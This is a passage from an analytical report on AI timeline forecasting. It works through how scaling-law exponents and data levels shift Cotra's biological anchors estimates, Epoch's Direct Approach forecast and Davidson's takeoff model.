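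The exponent 0.8 came from a mix of machine learning theory and experimental results, according to Epoch AI's *grokking bioanchors*, a visual guide to the model. Cotra later said she had relied heavily on Kaplan's paper. Her value is close to the 0.74 or 0.80 derived from Kaplan's overfitting relation, and more than twice the 0.37 implied by Kaplan's compute-optimal split. The model draws the exponent from a normal distribution with a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.2, so it already gives a 16% chance to values of 1 or more (own arithmetic).

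### From 10^31 to 10^33 FLOP

The model's pivot is a network with 10^12 parameters, which it expects to need 10^11.2 data points, or about 160 billion. A network with 3 × 10^14 parameters is 2.48 OOMs larger. At an exponent of 0.8, its data requirement is 0.8 × 2.48 = 1.98 OOMs larger, or about 1.5 × 10^13 data points. Multiplying the three medians gives

10^16 × 32 × (1.5 × 10^13) ≈ 5 × 10^30 FLOP

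which rounds to the 10^31 that Cotra reports for short horizons.

The match is looser for longer horizons. She reports medians of 3 × 10^34 FLOP for medium horizons and 10^38 for long ones, while the same multiplication gives 5 × 10^33 and 5 × 10^36. Some of this difference is rounding. Epoch AI lists the short and long medians as 10^32 and 10^37, and if the true values were near 3 × 10^31 and 3 × 10^37, each could be rounded up or down to a power of ten. The rest may arise because multiplying medians doesn't account for skew in the distributions. These differences don't affect how far a new exponent moves the estimate, which depends only on the size of the model relative to the pivot.

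The next table changes the exponent and the data level separately. The new data level is the 21.2 trillion tokens that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended for a model with a trillion parameters, 134 times as many as in Cotra's model. All figures are this report's own arithmetic.

| Exponent | Data level at 10^12 parameters | Data points for the brain-sized model | Training FLOP, short horizon | Change in OOMs |
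|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | Cotra's, 1.6 × 10^11 | 1.5 × 10^13 | 4.9 × 10^30 | – |
| 1 | Cotra's, 1.6 × 10^11 | 4.8 × 10^13 | 1.5 × 10^31 | +0.5 |
| 0.8 | Chinchilla's, 2.1 × 10^13 | 2.0 × 10^15 | 6.5 × 10^32 | +2.1 |
| 1 | Chinchilla's, 2.1 × 10^13 | 6.4 × 10^15 | 2.0 × 10^33 | +2.6 |

One reader had rebuilt the neural network part of the model in Guesstimate, an online tool for calculations with uncertain inputs, and tried both changes at once. The reader gave the exponent a normal distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.1, and set the median data level at a trillion parameters to Chinchilla's figure. The median compute requirement rose by about 2.5 OOMs, close to the 2.6 in the table. The data level accounts for about 2.1 OOMs of the increase and the exponent for only about 0.5.

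The 5th percentile of the replica's estimate rose by about 2 OOMs and the 95th by about 3.5, so the forecast became less certain even though the exponent's range had halved. This is probably because F and P increase together. If the brain does ten times as much computation as expected, F and P are both ten times larger, and the requirement rises by 1 + a OOMs, which is 1.8 OOMs at the old exponent and 2 at the new one. A higher exponent therefore magnifies any error in the estimate of the brain's computation.

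Changing the exponent in the formula without adjusting K gives a very different answer. The pivot implies a K of about 40. Holding K at 40 while the exponent goes from 0.8 to 1 raises the requirement by 2.9 OOMs instead of 0.5, because the line now pivots around a model with one parameter (own arithmetic). This is close to the replica's result, but only by coincidence, since the cause is different. It is also easy to use the wrong K, because a worked example in Cotra's report, about a model that learns new video games, uses 1,700. With that value, the short-horizon estimate would be about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, well above the median she gives.

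Cotra's data level was low partly because models in 2020 trained on little data by Chinchilla's standards, but it was low even for 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Cotra's law gives about 39 billion data points for a model of that size, and Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives 3.5 trillion (own arithmetic). Her model allowed for a large error, with a standard deviation of 1.5 OOMs on the data level. Chinchilla's figure is 1.4 standard deviations above her median, and she gave about an 8% chance to a value at least that high.

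Chinchilla's level is also uncertain. A trillion-parameter model would take about 10^26 FLOP to train, and Besiroglu and colleagues found that their fit is consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter at that scale. The correction to the level could therefore range from 1.4 to 2.4 OOMs (own arithmetic). Even 1.4 OOMs is nearly three times the effect of the exponent.

How much of the 2.6 OOMs comes from the exponent depends on the pivot, the point on the line that stays fixed when the slope changes. DeepMind never trained a trillion-parameter model, so its figure for that size is an extrapolation. A more natural pivot is Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. With that pivot, the exponent accounts for 0.7 OOMs and the level for 1.9. The level accounts for more than the exponent for any pivot near the models that DeepMind trained.

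### Hilton's estimate

Jacob Hilton, the lead author of the reinforcement learning study, calculated that transformative models would need about ten times more compute than Cotra had estimated if data grows in proportion to parameters instead of as parameters^0.8. He made the calculation soon after the Chinchilla paper came out, in a discussion beneath a post by the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2022), *[Link] Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. It assumes that transformative models will be 100,000 times larger than the models of that time. He thought the change would push timelines back by "on the order of a few years" for anyone who put weight on the neural network anchors.

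Hilton applies the pivot rule to a model 100,000 times (5 OOMs) larger than the pivot, so raising the exponent by 0.2 adds 1 OOM. His pivot is whatever he meant by current models. Cotra's median of 3 × 10^14 parameters is only about 1,700 times GPT-3's size and 4,300 times Chinchilla's, so with those models as pivots the same change adds 0.6 or 0.7 OOMs (own arithmetic). Hilton offered the factor of 100,000 as an example, and it isn't outlandish given Cotra's wide range for P, but it overstates the effect at her median.

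Hilton's estimate also assumes that developers were already using the right amount of data for models of the current size. Chinchilla's main finding was that they were using too little. GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two tokens per parameter, and raising that to 20 adds about 1.1 OOMs at GPT-3's own size, before any extrapolation (own arithmetic). Hilton's one OOM and the replica's 2.5 are therefore compatible, since only the replica corrected the amount of data at current model sizes.

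nostalgebraist added that the news mattered less than it first seemed, because Cotra's distribution for the exponent was broad and already gave substantial weight to values of 1 and above. This is a fair point about the exponent. The data level was further from what she expected, and neither of them discussed it.

### Which anchors use the exponent

Four of the six anchors use the data law. Three of them are the neural network anchors for short, medium and long horizons, which have weights of 20%, 30% and 15% in Cotra's report. Epoch AI gives the weights as 15%, 30% and 20%, which also add up to 65%. The fourth is the genome anchor, which has a weight of 10%. It assumes a model with as many parameters as the human genome has bytes, about 7.5 × 10^8, but the same 10^16 operations per subjective second as the other networks.

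The lifetime anchor, which has 5% of the weight, starts from the computation a brain does between birth and age 32. The evolution anchor, which has 10%, starts from the computation done by all animal nervous systems since the first neurons. Both estimate total operations directly, without assuming a model size, so the data exponent does not affect them. The remaining 10% covers the possibility that the requirement is larger than any anchor's estimate.

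Raising the exponent lowers the genome anchor's data requirement. The model has 3.1 OOMs fewer parameters than the pivot, so the extrapolation runs downwards, and a higher exponent makes the line fall further over that distance. The requirement drops from about 500 million data points at an exponent of 0.8 to about 120 million at 1, a fall of 0.6 OOMs (own arithmetic). Also adopting Chinchilla's data level would more than offset this drop, for a net rise of 1.5 OOMs.

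With the pivot at 10^12 parameters, the exponent matters slightly more for the genome anchor than for the brain-sized network, because the genome anchor is further from the pivot. Cotra remarks that uncertainty about the exponent matters less for the genome anchor, because models with about that many parameters already exist. That would be true if the pivot were among those models. A forecaster could avoid the problem by using the measured data requirement for models the size of the genome anchor. This requires no extrapolation, because DeepMind's runs covered 70 million to 16 billion parameters.

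The following table shows the results of the calculation for the published language exponents. The second and third columns use Cotra's pivot, and the fourth starts from Chinchilla's actual size and training data. All results are this report's own calculations.

| Source of the exponent | Short-horizon FLOP, Cotra's pivot | Change in OOMs | Short-horizon FLOP, Chinchilla as pivot | Change in genome anchor, Cotra's pivot, OOMs |
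|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues, compute-optimal split (0.37) | 4.2 × 10^29 | −1.1 | 1.0 × 10^31 | +1.3 |
| Kaplan and colleagues, overfitting relation (0.74) | 3.5 × 10^30 | −0.1 | 2.2 × 10^32 | +0.2 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, outliers included (0.76) | 3.9 × 10^30 | −0.1 | 2.6 × 10^32 | +0.1 |
| Cotra (0.80) | 4.9 × 10^30 | 0 | 3.6 × 10^32 | 0 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues (0.95) | 1.1 × 10^31 | +0.4 | 1.3 × 10^33 | −0.5 |
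| Hoffmann and colleagues, envelope method (1.00) | 1.5 × 10^31 | +0.5 | 1.9 × 10^33 | −0.6 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, IsoFLOP method (1.04) | 1.9 × 10^31 | +0.6 | 2.7 × 10^33 | −0.8 |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, parametric method (1.2) | 4.8 × 10^31 | +1.0 | 1.0 × 10^34 | −1.3 |

With Cotra's pivot, the estimates range over about two orders of magnitude, or 1.1 without Kaplan's compute-optimal exponent, which later work has largely explained away. With Chinchilla as the pivot, the extrapolation is longer and the same fits differ by 1.7 orders of magnitude. The replication's 80% interval, from 0.87 to 1.04, corresponds to a range of 0.4 orders of magnitude with Cotra's pivot and 0.6 with Chinchilla.

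The reinforcement learning results would widen the range if forecasters took them at face value. Data exponents between 0.25 and 1.5 would put the short-horizon estimate between 1.4 orders of magnitude below Cotra's and 1.7 above it (own arithmetic). Hilton and colleagues discuss her framework at the end of their paper and advise against taking the results at face value, because flaws in their experiments could account for the spread in exponents.

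### From orders of magnitude to years

Cotra expected three trends to make more effective compute affordable. As Epoch AI summarises them, algorithmic efficiency doubles every two to three years, the price of computation halves about every 2.5 years, and from 2025 spending on the largest training run doubles every two years. If algorithmic efficiency doubles every 2.5 years, the three trends add 0.12 + 0.12 + 0.15, or about 0.39 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year (own arithmetic). She capped spending at 1% of the GDP of the largest economy. Once spending reaches that cap, it can grow only as fast as the economy, and the total falls to about 0.24 OOMs a year. Price declines stop after six OOMs, and algorithmic progress has limits that vary by anchor, so very large compute requirements take even longer to meet.

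Growth since 2020 has been much faster. Astral Codex Ten cites 10.7-fold growth a year, which is 1.03 OOMs. The blog attributes a figure of 3.6-fold to Cotra, which is 0.56 OOMs. That is higher than 0.39, perhaps because she expected spending to rise rapidly between 2020 and 2025.

| Change in the requirement | OOMs | Years at 0.39 OOMs a year | Years at 0.24 | Years at 1.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
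| Exponent from 0.8 to 1 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 2.1 | 0.5 |
| Hilton's example | 1.0 | 2.6 | 4.2 | 1.0 |
| Chinchilla's data level | 2.1 | 5.4 | 8.8 | 2.1 |
| Exponent and data level | 2.6 | 6.7 | 10.9 | 2.5 |
| Median short horizon to median long horizon | 6.0 | 15 | 25 | 6 |

*Own arithmetic.*

Cotra's slower rate applies if spending has reached its cap by the time the required compute becomes affordable, and the faster rate applies if it hasn't. If the largest training run cost a billion dollars in 2025 and the cost doubled every two years, it would reach $250 billion, roughly 1% of US GDP, in about 2041. Cotra's median date is about 2050, so the slower rate is probably the better guide for that date. Revising an anchor whose requirement might be met in the 2030s would move the forecast by fewer years.

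These are delays for a single neural network anchor. The combined forecast moves less, because some of its weight is on anchors that do not use the exponent and the genome anchor moves the other way. Weighting each change by Cotra's probabilities gives a shift of about 0.3 OOMs if only the exponent changes and about 1.8 OOMs if the data level changes too. At 0.24 OOMs a year, her median of 2050 would become about 2051 in the first case and about 2058 in the second. These estimates are rough (own arithmetic). Exact ones would need her full distributions, because an anchor affects the median only to the extent that it puts probability near the median.

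The forecast doesn't depend much on the exact weights given to the anchors. Cotra told Filan that she had tried weighting all six anchors equally, and then weighting only the three neural network anchors equally. In both cases, the chance of transformative AI within 30 years was similar to her own estimate. But using only the neural network anchors makes the whole forecast depend on the data scaling law.

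### Horizon length and the size of the brain

Cotra called horizon length her "biggest source of uncertainty" in the neural network anchors. She considered everything from one subjective second to several years plausible, and her three horizon categories together cover nine orders of magnitude (OOMs). The formula multiplies compute by horizon length (H), so each additional OOM of horizon adds one OOM of compute, while an error of 0.2 in the data exponent adds half an OOM.

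The case for a long horizon starts from Cotra's view that a transformative model would have to learn new skills about as efficiently as a person does. She thought ordinary training methods were far too inefficient to achieve this directly, so training would have to search for a model that is itself a good learner. Evolution may have run a similar search, with feedback arriving once a generation. If so, a single data point could take months or years of experience.

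She also gave several reasons why the horizon might be shorter. People can reward a model for steps likely to lead to success, so that it doesn't have to wait for the outcome. A long decision may break down into short steps of reasoning that a model can learn one at a time. Skills learned over short periods may carry over to longer ones, so that the model needs few long examples. OpenAI's system for the game Dota 2 trained with a horizon of about two minutes, although a match takes about 20 minutes. It still played at a high level because its fast tactical play made up for weaker strategy.

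If a task mixes skills with different horizons, the average horizon can be extremely sensitive to the mixture. In one of Cotra's examples, a fraction q of the data goes to skills with the shortest horizon, the same fraction of what remains goes to the next shortest, and so on up to a horizon of a billion seconds. The effective horizon is 4.4 years at q = 0.2 and 15 minutes at q = 0.8. These differ by 5.2 OOMs (own arithmetic), about ten times the effect of moving the data exponent from 0.8 to 1. Cotra chose q for illustration and did not measure it.

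Hilton and colleagues used their digit-recognition task to test whether data requirements grow in proportion to the horizon. The number of interactions needed to reach 99% accuracy was roughly a constant plus a term proportional to the horizon. They attribute this to two kinds of noise in the training signal. Noise from the task itself stays the same at any horizon, while noise from uncertainty about which earlier action led to a reward grows with the horizon. Once the horizon is long enough, the second kind dominates, and multiplying data requirements by the horizon length, as Cotra does, works well. At short horizons the constant matters too, so lengthening the horizon from one second to 32 may require much less than 32 times as much data.

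The theory assumes that each step is independent of the last, and it leaves out exploration, an agent's need to try things to discover what earns a reward. Cotra's long-horizon tasks would involve both exploration and steps that depend on earlier ones, so the result is weak evidence about a model that learns from year-long episodes.

Hilton and colleagues' results also show that the data level can vary widely between tasks. The fitted exponents for Dota 2 and for the digit task with a horizon of one step are very similar, yet a model of the same size needs about 2,000 times as much training (3.3 OOMs) on Dota 2 to use compute efficiently. They also cite earlier work in which small images needed about 20 times as much training (1.3 OOMs) as language. Chinchilla's ratio of 20 tokens per parameter comes from language, and the ratio for a transformative model trained on something else could differ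 by that much even if the exponent were the same.

The estimate of the brain's FLOP/s may matter even more than the horizon length. When Filan asked which inputs were the most important to get right, Cotra put the brain's FLOP/s first and horizon length second, and she did not name the data exponent. She was probably right to leave it out, but the exponent, a, does affect how much the brain estimate matters, since each OOM in that estimate adds 1 + a OOMs to the training compute required.

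### Did Chinchilla make the forecast later or earlier?

In the discussion with Hilton, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo replied that Chinchilla should shorten timelines overall. He reasoned that Chinchilla had shown earlier training runs were inefficient, so developers could now reach any given level of performance with less compute. In Cotra's terms, he added, a transformative model would need fewer parameters than she had thought.

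nostalgebraist agreed that the discovery should bring transformative AI closer in reality, unless developers ran short of data. It still lengthens the biological anchors forecast, because that forecast fixes the number of parameters by reference to the brain. More data for each parameter then simply means more compute. The model is always waiting for a "sufficiently expensive model", as he put it, and gives no credit when a model of that size turns out to be more capable.

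Hilton thought the shortening effect was small. To cancel the delay, Chinchilla would have to represent several years of progress beyond what forecasters had already expected, and he did not think it came close. A rough check with the replication's published exponents supports him. If Chinchilla's split between model size and data was the best one, the exponents imply that a run with that split could have matched the loss of Gopher, DeepMind's earlier model, with about half of Gopher's compute (own arithmetic). That saving is 0.3 orders of magnitude, or less than a year of growth at Cotra's faster rate.

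The saving would have been much larger if developers had kept following Kaplan's rule. Their models would have grown steadily more oversized, and the same exponents imply a nearly thousandfold waste, or about three OOMs, by 10^31 FLOP (own arithmetic). But a developer would very likely have noticed the mistake long before then, so how many years the discovery saved depends on how long the error would otherwise have lasted.

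Kokotajlo's remark about parameters suggests another way to weigh the two effects. In Cotra's model with an exponent of 1, making the network ten times smaller cuts the requirement a hundredfold, since both F and P shrink. A network about 20 times smaller would cancel the 2.6 OOM increase. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher at a quarter of the size, and a transformative model four times smaller than Cotra assumed would offset 1.2 OOMs, a little under half of the increase (own arithmetic). Whether to make that adjustment depends on how the forecast uses the brain. If the brain indicates how much computation intelligence requires, a better training method gives no reason to shrink the model. If it only stands in for a level of ability, the model should shrink as training improves.

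In a 2022 update to her forecast, Cotra kept model size fixed and so counted the Chinchilla result as a reason to expect transformative AI later. She acknowledged that it would be a reason to expect it sooner for someone who starts from how capable existing models seem and then asks how much more compute is needed. Her median still moved from around 2050 to around 2040, partly because she had come to think that training with short horizons was more likely to be enough.

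## How much do forecasts based on language-model loss move when the fit is corrected?

Epoch's Direct Approach starts from how well a transformative model must perform, whereas Cotra's biological anchors forecast starts from how large it must be. Evidence that loss falls faster with compute therefore makes the Direct Approach forecast earlier. Replacing DeepMind's constants with the replication's lowers the compute requirement by about 2.6 orders of magnitude, from roughly 10^35 to 3 × 10^32 FLOP (own arithmetic). This makes the forecast two or three years earlier if compute is growing quickly when the requirement comes within reach, and about ten years earlier if it is growing slowly. Epoch AI's published forecast still uses DeepMind's constants.

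### From loss to a length of text

Barnett and Besiroglu imagine a judge who reads text one token at a time and tries to decide whether a human expert or a model wrote it. The better the imitation, the more text the judge needs. Their central assumption is that "indistinguishability implies competence", meaning that if nobody can tell a model's scientific papers from a scientist's, the model can do the thinking such papers require.

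The reducible loss, L − E, tells us how much text the judge needs. It measures how far the model's probabilities for the next token are from the true ones. It is also the average evidence that one token gives to an ideal judge, who knows both sets of probabilities exactly. The judge starts at even odds and stops at 90% confidence, which means odds of nine to one. The natural logarithm of nine is about 2.2. A judge who stops there is wrong one time in ten, so the average net movement is (0.9 − 0.1) × 2.2, or 1.76, and

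tokens an ideal judge needs ≈ 1.76 / (L − E)

People miss most of the evidence that a model wrote a text. Barnett and Besiroglu therefore multiply the number of tokens an ideal judge would need by a slowdown factor, for which Epoch's staff guessed a median of about 53. They call the resulting length k-performance. With DeepMind's constants, Chinchilla had a reducible loss of about 0.24. At that loss, an ideal judge would need 7 tokens to recognize its text as a model's, and a human judge would need about 390, or roughly 290 words (own arithmetic).

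The forecaster then chooses how much text a model must write convincingly to count as transformative. Epoch AI uses scientific papers, because a model that could automate science would probably transform the economy. It puts the average paper at 5,600 tokens, but its staff gave an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 for the length required, which implies a median of about 21,000. If a human judge needs 21,000 tokens, an ideal judge needs about 400, so the reducible loss has to fall to 0.0044, which is 1/54 of Chinchilla's (own arithmetic).

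The scaling law converts that loss into compute, and projections of spending, chips and algorithms convert the compute into a date. Epoch AI's median is 2029, with an 80% range from 2025 to 2084 and a 57% chance of transformative AI by 2030. Barnett introduced the method in a blog post, *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*. At the time, he thought it would most likely prove useless for forecasting, though he suspected that the existing models were even worse.

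### Why a small change in γ matters so much

The length of text a judge needs is inversely proportional to reducible loss, which falls as C^(−γ), so the length grows as C^γ. Turning that around gives

compute required ∝ (length of text)^(1/γ)

The relationship between compute and k-performance that Barnett and Besiroglu call linear is linear only on logarithmic axes. At γ = 0.154, ten times as much compute makes the convincing text only 1.4 times as long, and making it a hundred times as long takes 13.0 OOMs more compute. At the replication's value of 0.178, the same hundredfold increase takes 11.2 OOMs, so raising the exponent by 0.024 removes 1.8 OOMs (own arithmetic).

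Biological anchors forecasts are much less sensitive to their scaling exponent than the Direct Approach is. Cotra's data exponent applies over the 2.5 OOMs between her pivot and a brain-sized network, so raising it by 10%, from 0.8 to 0.88, adds 0.2 OOMs to the compute requirement. The Direct Approach extrapolates about 11.3 OOMs from Chinchilla's compute to its requirement, and that distance is inversely proportional to γ, so raising γ by 10% lowers the requirement by about one OOM (own arithmetic).

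Dividing by γ also magnifies the uncertainty in the guesses about judges and texts. The 15th and 85th percentiles for the slowdown factor, about 10 and 290, are 1.5 OOMs apart, which becomes 9.6 OOMs of compute at the original γ and 8.2 at the corrected one. With uncertainty about text length included, the 80% interval for the requirement is about 18 OOMs wide, even with the scaling law held fixed (own arithmetic). Barnett and Besiroglu had criticised Cotra's model for producing a distribution that spanned more than 20 OOMs.

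### The requirement with the corrected constants

The next table uses the median text length and slowdown factor, along with each fit's full set of constants. All the figures except the loss floors are this report's own calculations.

| Fit | γ | Loss floor E | Chinchilla's reducible loss | Compute required, FLOP | Change in OOMs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues, rounded | 0.154 | 1.69 | 0.24 | 1.2 × 10^35 | – |
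| Hoffmann and colleagues, unrounded exponents | 0.155 | 1.69 | 0.22 | 6.0 × 10^34 | −0.3 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.178 | 1.82 | 0.16 | 2.9 × 10^32 | −2.6 |
| Besiroglu and colleagues, outliers included | 0.196 | 1.89 | 0.12 | 1.3 × 10^31 | −3.9 |

The steeper slope accounts for about 1.6 of the 2.6 OOMs. The other 1.0 comes from the starting point, because the corrected fit's higher loss floor and different coefficients together imply that Chinchilla was already closer to perfect imitation than it was under the original fit. Putting the five disputed training runs back lowers the requirement by another 1.3 OOMs.

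A forecaster who updated only the exponents and kept DeepMind's coefficients would get 2 × 10^30 FLOP, which is 4.7 orders of magnitude lower (own arithmetic). That overstates the change by more than two orders of magnitude, because keeping the coefficients fixed makes the fitted line pivot at a model with one parameter, far smaller than any model used in the fit.

Epoch AI may have made a related mistake in handling uncertainty. It gives α and β a standard deviation of 0.05 each, and A and B a standard deviation of 25. If the simulation draws the four values independently, as that description suggests, the line again pivots about a one-parameter model. Varying γ by one standard deviation either way then moves the requirement between about 10^31 and 10^40 FLOP. If the line pivoted about Chinchilla instead, the same variation would move the requirement across a range of less than three OOMs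 (own arithmetic). Epoch AI also prints A as 306, whereas DeepMind's value was 406. This may be a misprint, but if the simulation used 306, that lowered the requirement by about 0.4 OOMs.

In *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett suggests a better way to choose the slowdown factor. The reader estimates how long a text Chinchilla can write coherently, then picks the slowdown that matches. The forecast then extrapolates from Chinchilla, so the loss floor and the coefficients no longer affect it. Suppose a human judge needed 400 tokens to recognize Chinchilla's text as machine-written. Getting from 400 to 21,000 tokens would take 11.2 OOMs more compute at the original γ and 9.6 at the corrected one, so the correction would change the estimate by 1.6 OOMs instead of 2.6 (own arithmetic).

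Barnett and Besiroglu also propose an experiment to measure the slowdown directly. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure who wrote it, with rewards for speed and for accurate confidence. The result could easily change the forecast more than correcting the fit does. If trained judges were ten times slower than an ideal judge, rather than 53 times, the requirement would rise by 4.1 OOMs at the corrected γ (own arithmetic).

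### How many years is the correction worth?

In May 2024, a month after the replication, the research group Convergence Analysis published the closest thing to a rerun of Epoch's forecast, *Now THIS is forecasting*. The group copied Epoch's Python notebook and swapped in the new constants. The median arrival date for transformative AI moved from 2054 to 2044, and the chance of it arriving by 2030 rose from 10% to 19%. With the outliers included, the median was 2040.

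The notebook's dates differ from those of the interactive model, and Convergence Analysis warned readers not to treat them as an updated forecast, but the size of the change is still informative. The median requirement fell from 10^36 to 10^34 FLOP. Both figures are rounded to the nearest order of magnitude (OOM), so they are consistent with a fall of 2.6 OOMs. If that fall moves the median date by ten years, effective compute grows by only about a quarter of an OOM a year around that date, as one would expect after spending has reached its cap.

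In the interactive model, the median date comes while compute is still growing fast. Epoch AI assumes that spending on the largest training run roughly triples every year, which adds almost half an order of magnitude of compute, and better chips and algorithms bring total growth close to one order of magnitude a year. The corrected constants would probably move a 2029 median about two years earlier (own arithmetic). They could not move it much further, because Epoch AI lowers the probability of compute requirements close to what developers had already used by 2023 without producing transformative AI. Convergence Analysis tried various settings for text length and slowdown, and never got a median earlier than 2025.

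One reader of Barnett's post converted compute into years another way, by entering both ends of Barnett's central estimate of the requirement, 10^30 and 10^35 FLOP, into Davidson's takeoff model. The model gave dates of 2029 and 2044, or about three years per order of magnitude, so the correction would shift the forecast by eight years. When the reader doubled the returns to software research from 1.25 to 2.5, the range narrowed to between 2027 and 2033, and the correction would shift the forecast by about three years (own arithmetic).

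Epoch AI does not appear to have rerun the forecast. The interactive model's update log ends in March 2024, the month before Epoch researchers published the replication, and the page still gives DeepMind's exponents. Convergence Analysis reported that Epoch planned to update the model. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Epoch went back to the biological anchors method for the compute requirement in a later model, GATE.

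The interactive model let users change the text length, the slowdown factor, and the assumptions about spending, hardware and algorithms, but not the scaling law. Epoch AI disabled the controls in March 2024, according to the log, but left the code available, so anyone who wants to test the exponents has to run the code.

Changing the other inputs moved the median substantially. When Convergence Analysis made the required text ten times as long, the median moved from 2033 to 2057. This is again the 1/γ effect, since a tenfold increase in length takes 6.5 OOMs more compute at the original γ and 5.6 at the corrected one (own arithmetic). When judges were assumed to be only two to five times slower than ideal, the median moved to 2076.

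The speed of growth matters about as much. Hadshar worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to enter predictions from a 2022 forecasting tournament into Epoch's Direct Approach model (*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*). Epoch's defaults at the time gave a median of 2036. Inputs from the tournament's experts gave 2052, and inputs from its superforecasters, who have strong records of prediction, gave 2065. The difference came mainly from growth in spending, which the superforecasters put at 6% to 11% a year and Epoch at 34% to 91%. Epoch has since raised its range to between 146% and 246%.

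### Does a lower loss mean a more capable model?

Even a perfectly measured γ predicts only loss. DeepMind fitted its law to models trained mostly on internet text, and scientific papers may have a different exponent or loss floor. Barnett and Besiroglu say that the law strictly applies only to the models and dataset used to fit it, though they consider the choice of text length an even larger uncertainty.

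Several readers of *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI* doubted that a model able to imitate scientific papers could therefore do science. One pointed out that an important new paper goes beyond all earlier papers, so a model that matches existing ones may only be good at restating what scientists already know. Another asked what happens if developers keep adding text unrelated to science, since average loss could keep falling while scientific ability stayed the same. A third objected that most science requires observing the world, which reading cannot replace.

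Barnett replied to the first objection that language models already write original work, such as new poems, so they seem to learn how to produce human-quality work and not just copy it. He largely accepted the third, saying that the method predicts when models can reason reliably over long texts and that their effect on science might come later. I think the second objection is the most serious for a forecaster who relies on γ, because it means that a change in the training data could change what a given loss implies about ability.

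Barnett also conceded that forecasters may need benchmark results instead of loss. One reader had found that losses calculated from DeepMind's law correlated well with scores on the MMLU exam questions.

A forecaster could skip loss and fit benchmark scores directly to compute, but that fit has its own exponent. If the negative logarithm of accuracy falls as C^(−δ), going from 80% to 99% accuracy takes 9.0 OOMs of compute at δ = 0.15 and 7.5 at δ = 0.18 (own arithmetic, with illustrative exponents). A change in the exponent is magnified by the same amount as before. Different benchmarks could also have different exponents, and the forecaster would still have to decide which score on which benchmark counts as transformative.

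### Is the requirement an upper bound?

Barnett and Besiroglu's main defence is that they estimate the most compute a developer would need, not the amount that will prove necessary. Perfect imitation is enough to show competence, but a model can be competent without it. For example, a program can play Go extremely well and still be easy to tell from a human player. Developers may also find ways to automate reasoning that take less compute than training a model to copy people.

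Epoch AI thinks the bound is unlikely to be more than a few OOMs too high if models of the current kind remain dominant. To allow for this, it multiplies the gap in OOMs between 10^25 FLOP and the requirement by 5/7. This adjustment lowers the original median requirement from about 10^35 to 10^32 FLOP, a larger change than the corrected fit makes. It also reduces the effect of the correction from 2.6 OOMs to 1.9 (own arithmetic). Epoch AI chose the fraction by judgement and gives no calculation for it.

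Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, liked the approach but described its result as a forecast of an upper bound, conditional on the scaling law continuing to hold. He expected most of the uncertainty to come from that condition. He also noted that the law's four fitted constants allow a lot of freedom, with the loss floor as a fifth that researchers can estimate only alongside the others.

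He also had doubts about how the formula treats the judge. A model might write almost perfectly but occasionally make an obvious mistake, like the malformed hands in some AI-generated pictures. One such mistake would take the judge well past 90% confidence, whereas the formula assumes that the judge stops almost exactly there. Judges who knew they were updating too slowly could also update faster, which would lower the slowdown factor and raise the requirement.

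The loss floor may be the weakest part of the bound. The formula works only if E, the fitted floor, equals the true unpredictability of human text. Barnett accepted that DeepMind's models might never reach that level, partly because they can take only a limited amount of text into account at once. The standard error on the replication's floor is 0.03, about seven times the reducible loss that the forecast requires. If the true floor were 0.03 lower than the fitted one, a human judge could tell even an infinitely large model's text from a human's after about 3,100 tokens (own arithmetic). No amount of compute would then raise that number to the required 21,000, and the method would give no upper bound.

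## Which exponents decide how fast takeoff models run?

Apart from the compute requirement, the speed of Davidson's takeoff model depends mainly on three exponents. They set how much research improves software, how much effort researchers waste when many work at once, and how far plentiful AI work can make up for the tasks AI can't yet do. Only the first comes from a direct measurement. Davidson compared an estimate of algorithmic efficiency with a count of paper authors, then halved the result because he expected slower progress towards transformative AI than on the benchmark behind that estimate.

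His range for that first exponent, r, is 0.8 to 5. If r is above 1, AI systems that have taken over software research improve faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips, but if it is below 1, their improvement slows unless they get more chips.

### From compute to research and back

The model is built around a loop. Larger training runs produce AI that can do more tasks, including research. More research improves software and chips, which make the next training run larger. *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduces Epoch AI's public implementation of the model, in which users can change the inputs.

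At each time step, the model calculates the effective compute in the largest training run and looks up what share of cognitive tasks AI can do. Davidson weights the tasks by what people earned from them in 2020. AI takes over a task once a developer has done a large enough training run and there are enough chips to replace everyone doing it. The chips are rarely the obstacle, because a developer with enough compute to train such a system can run a vast number of copies. People then move to the tasks that remain. AI also raises economic output, which pays for more chips. Once AI can automate about 6% of tasks, investors "wake up" and spend more.

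The first part of Davidson's full report, *Takeoff speeds report*, gives a simple formula for the research step. If L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f is the fraction of research tasks AI has taken over, then

research input = L^(1−f) × C^f

The exponent f rises as the model runs. Ten times as much compute raises research input by only 26% when f is 0.1, but more than triples it when f is 0.5 (own arithmetic). When effective compute grows at 100% a year, AI adds more to research growth than new human researchers do once f passes about 0.25.

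Progress is therefore slow for a long time and then very fast. The median doubling time for software is 2.9 years ten years before full automation, 2.4 years with five years to go, 1.2 years with two years to go, and about ten weeks in the last year. The figures for FLOP per dollar are similar.

### The effective FLOP gap

How long takeoff lasts depends on how much more compute it takes to train AI for hard tasks than for easy ones. Davidson measures this with the effective FLOP gap, the effective compute needed to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks divided by the effective compute needed for AI that can do 20% of them. His best guess is 10^36 FLOP for all tasks and 10^32 for 20%, a gap of four orders of magnitude (OOMs), but he considers anything from one to eight OOMs plausible.

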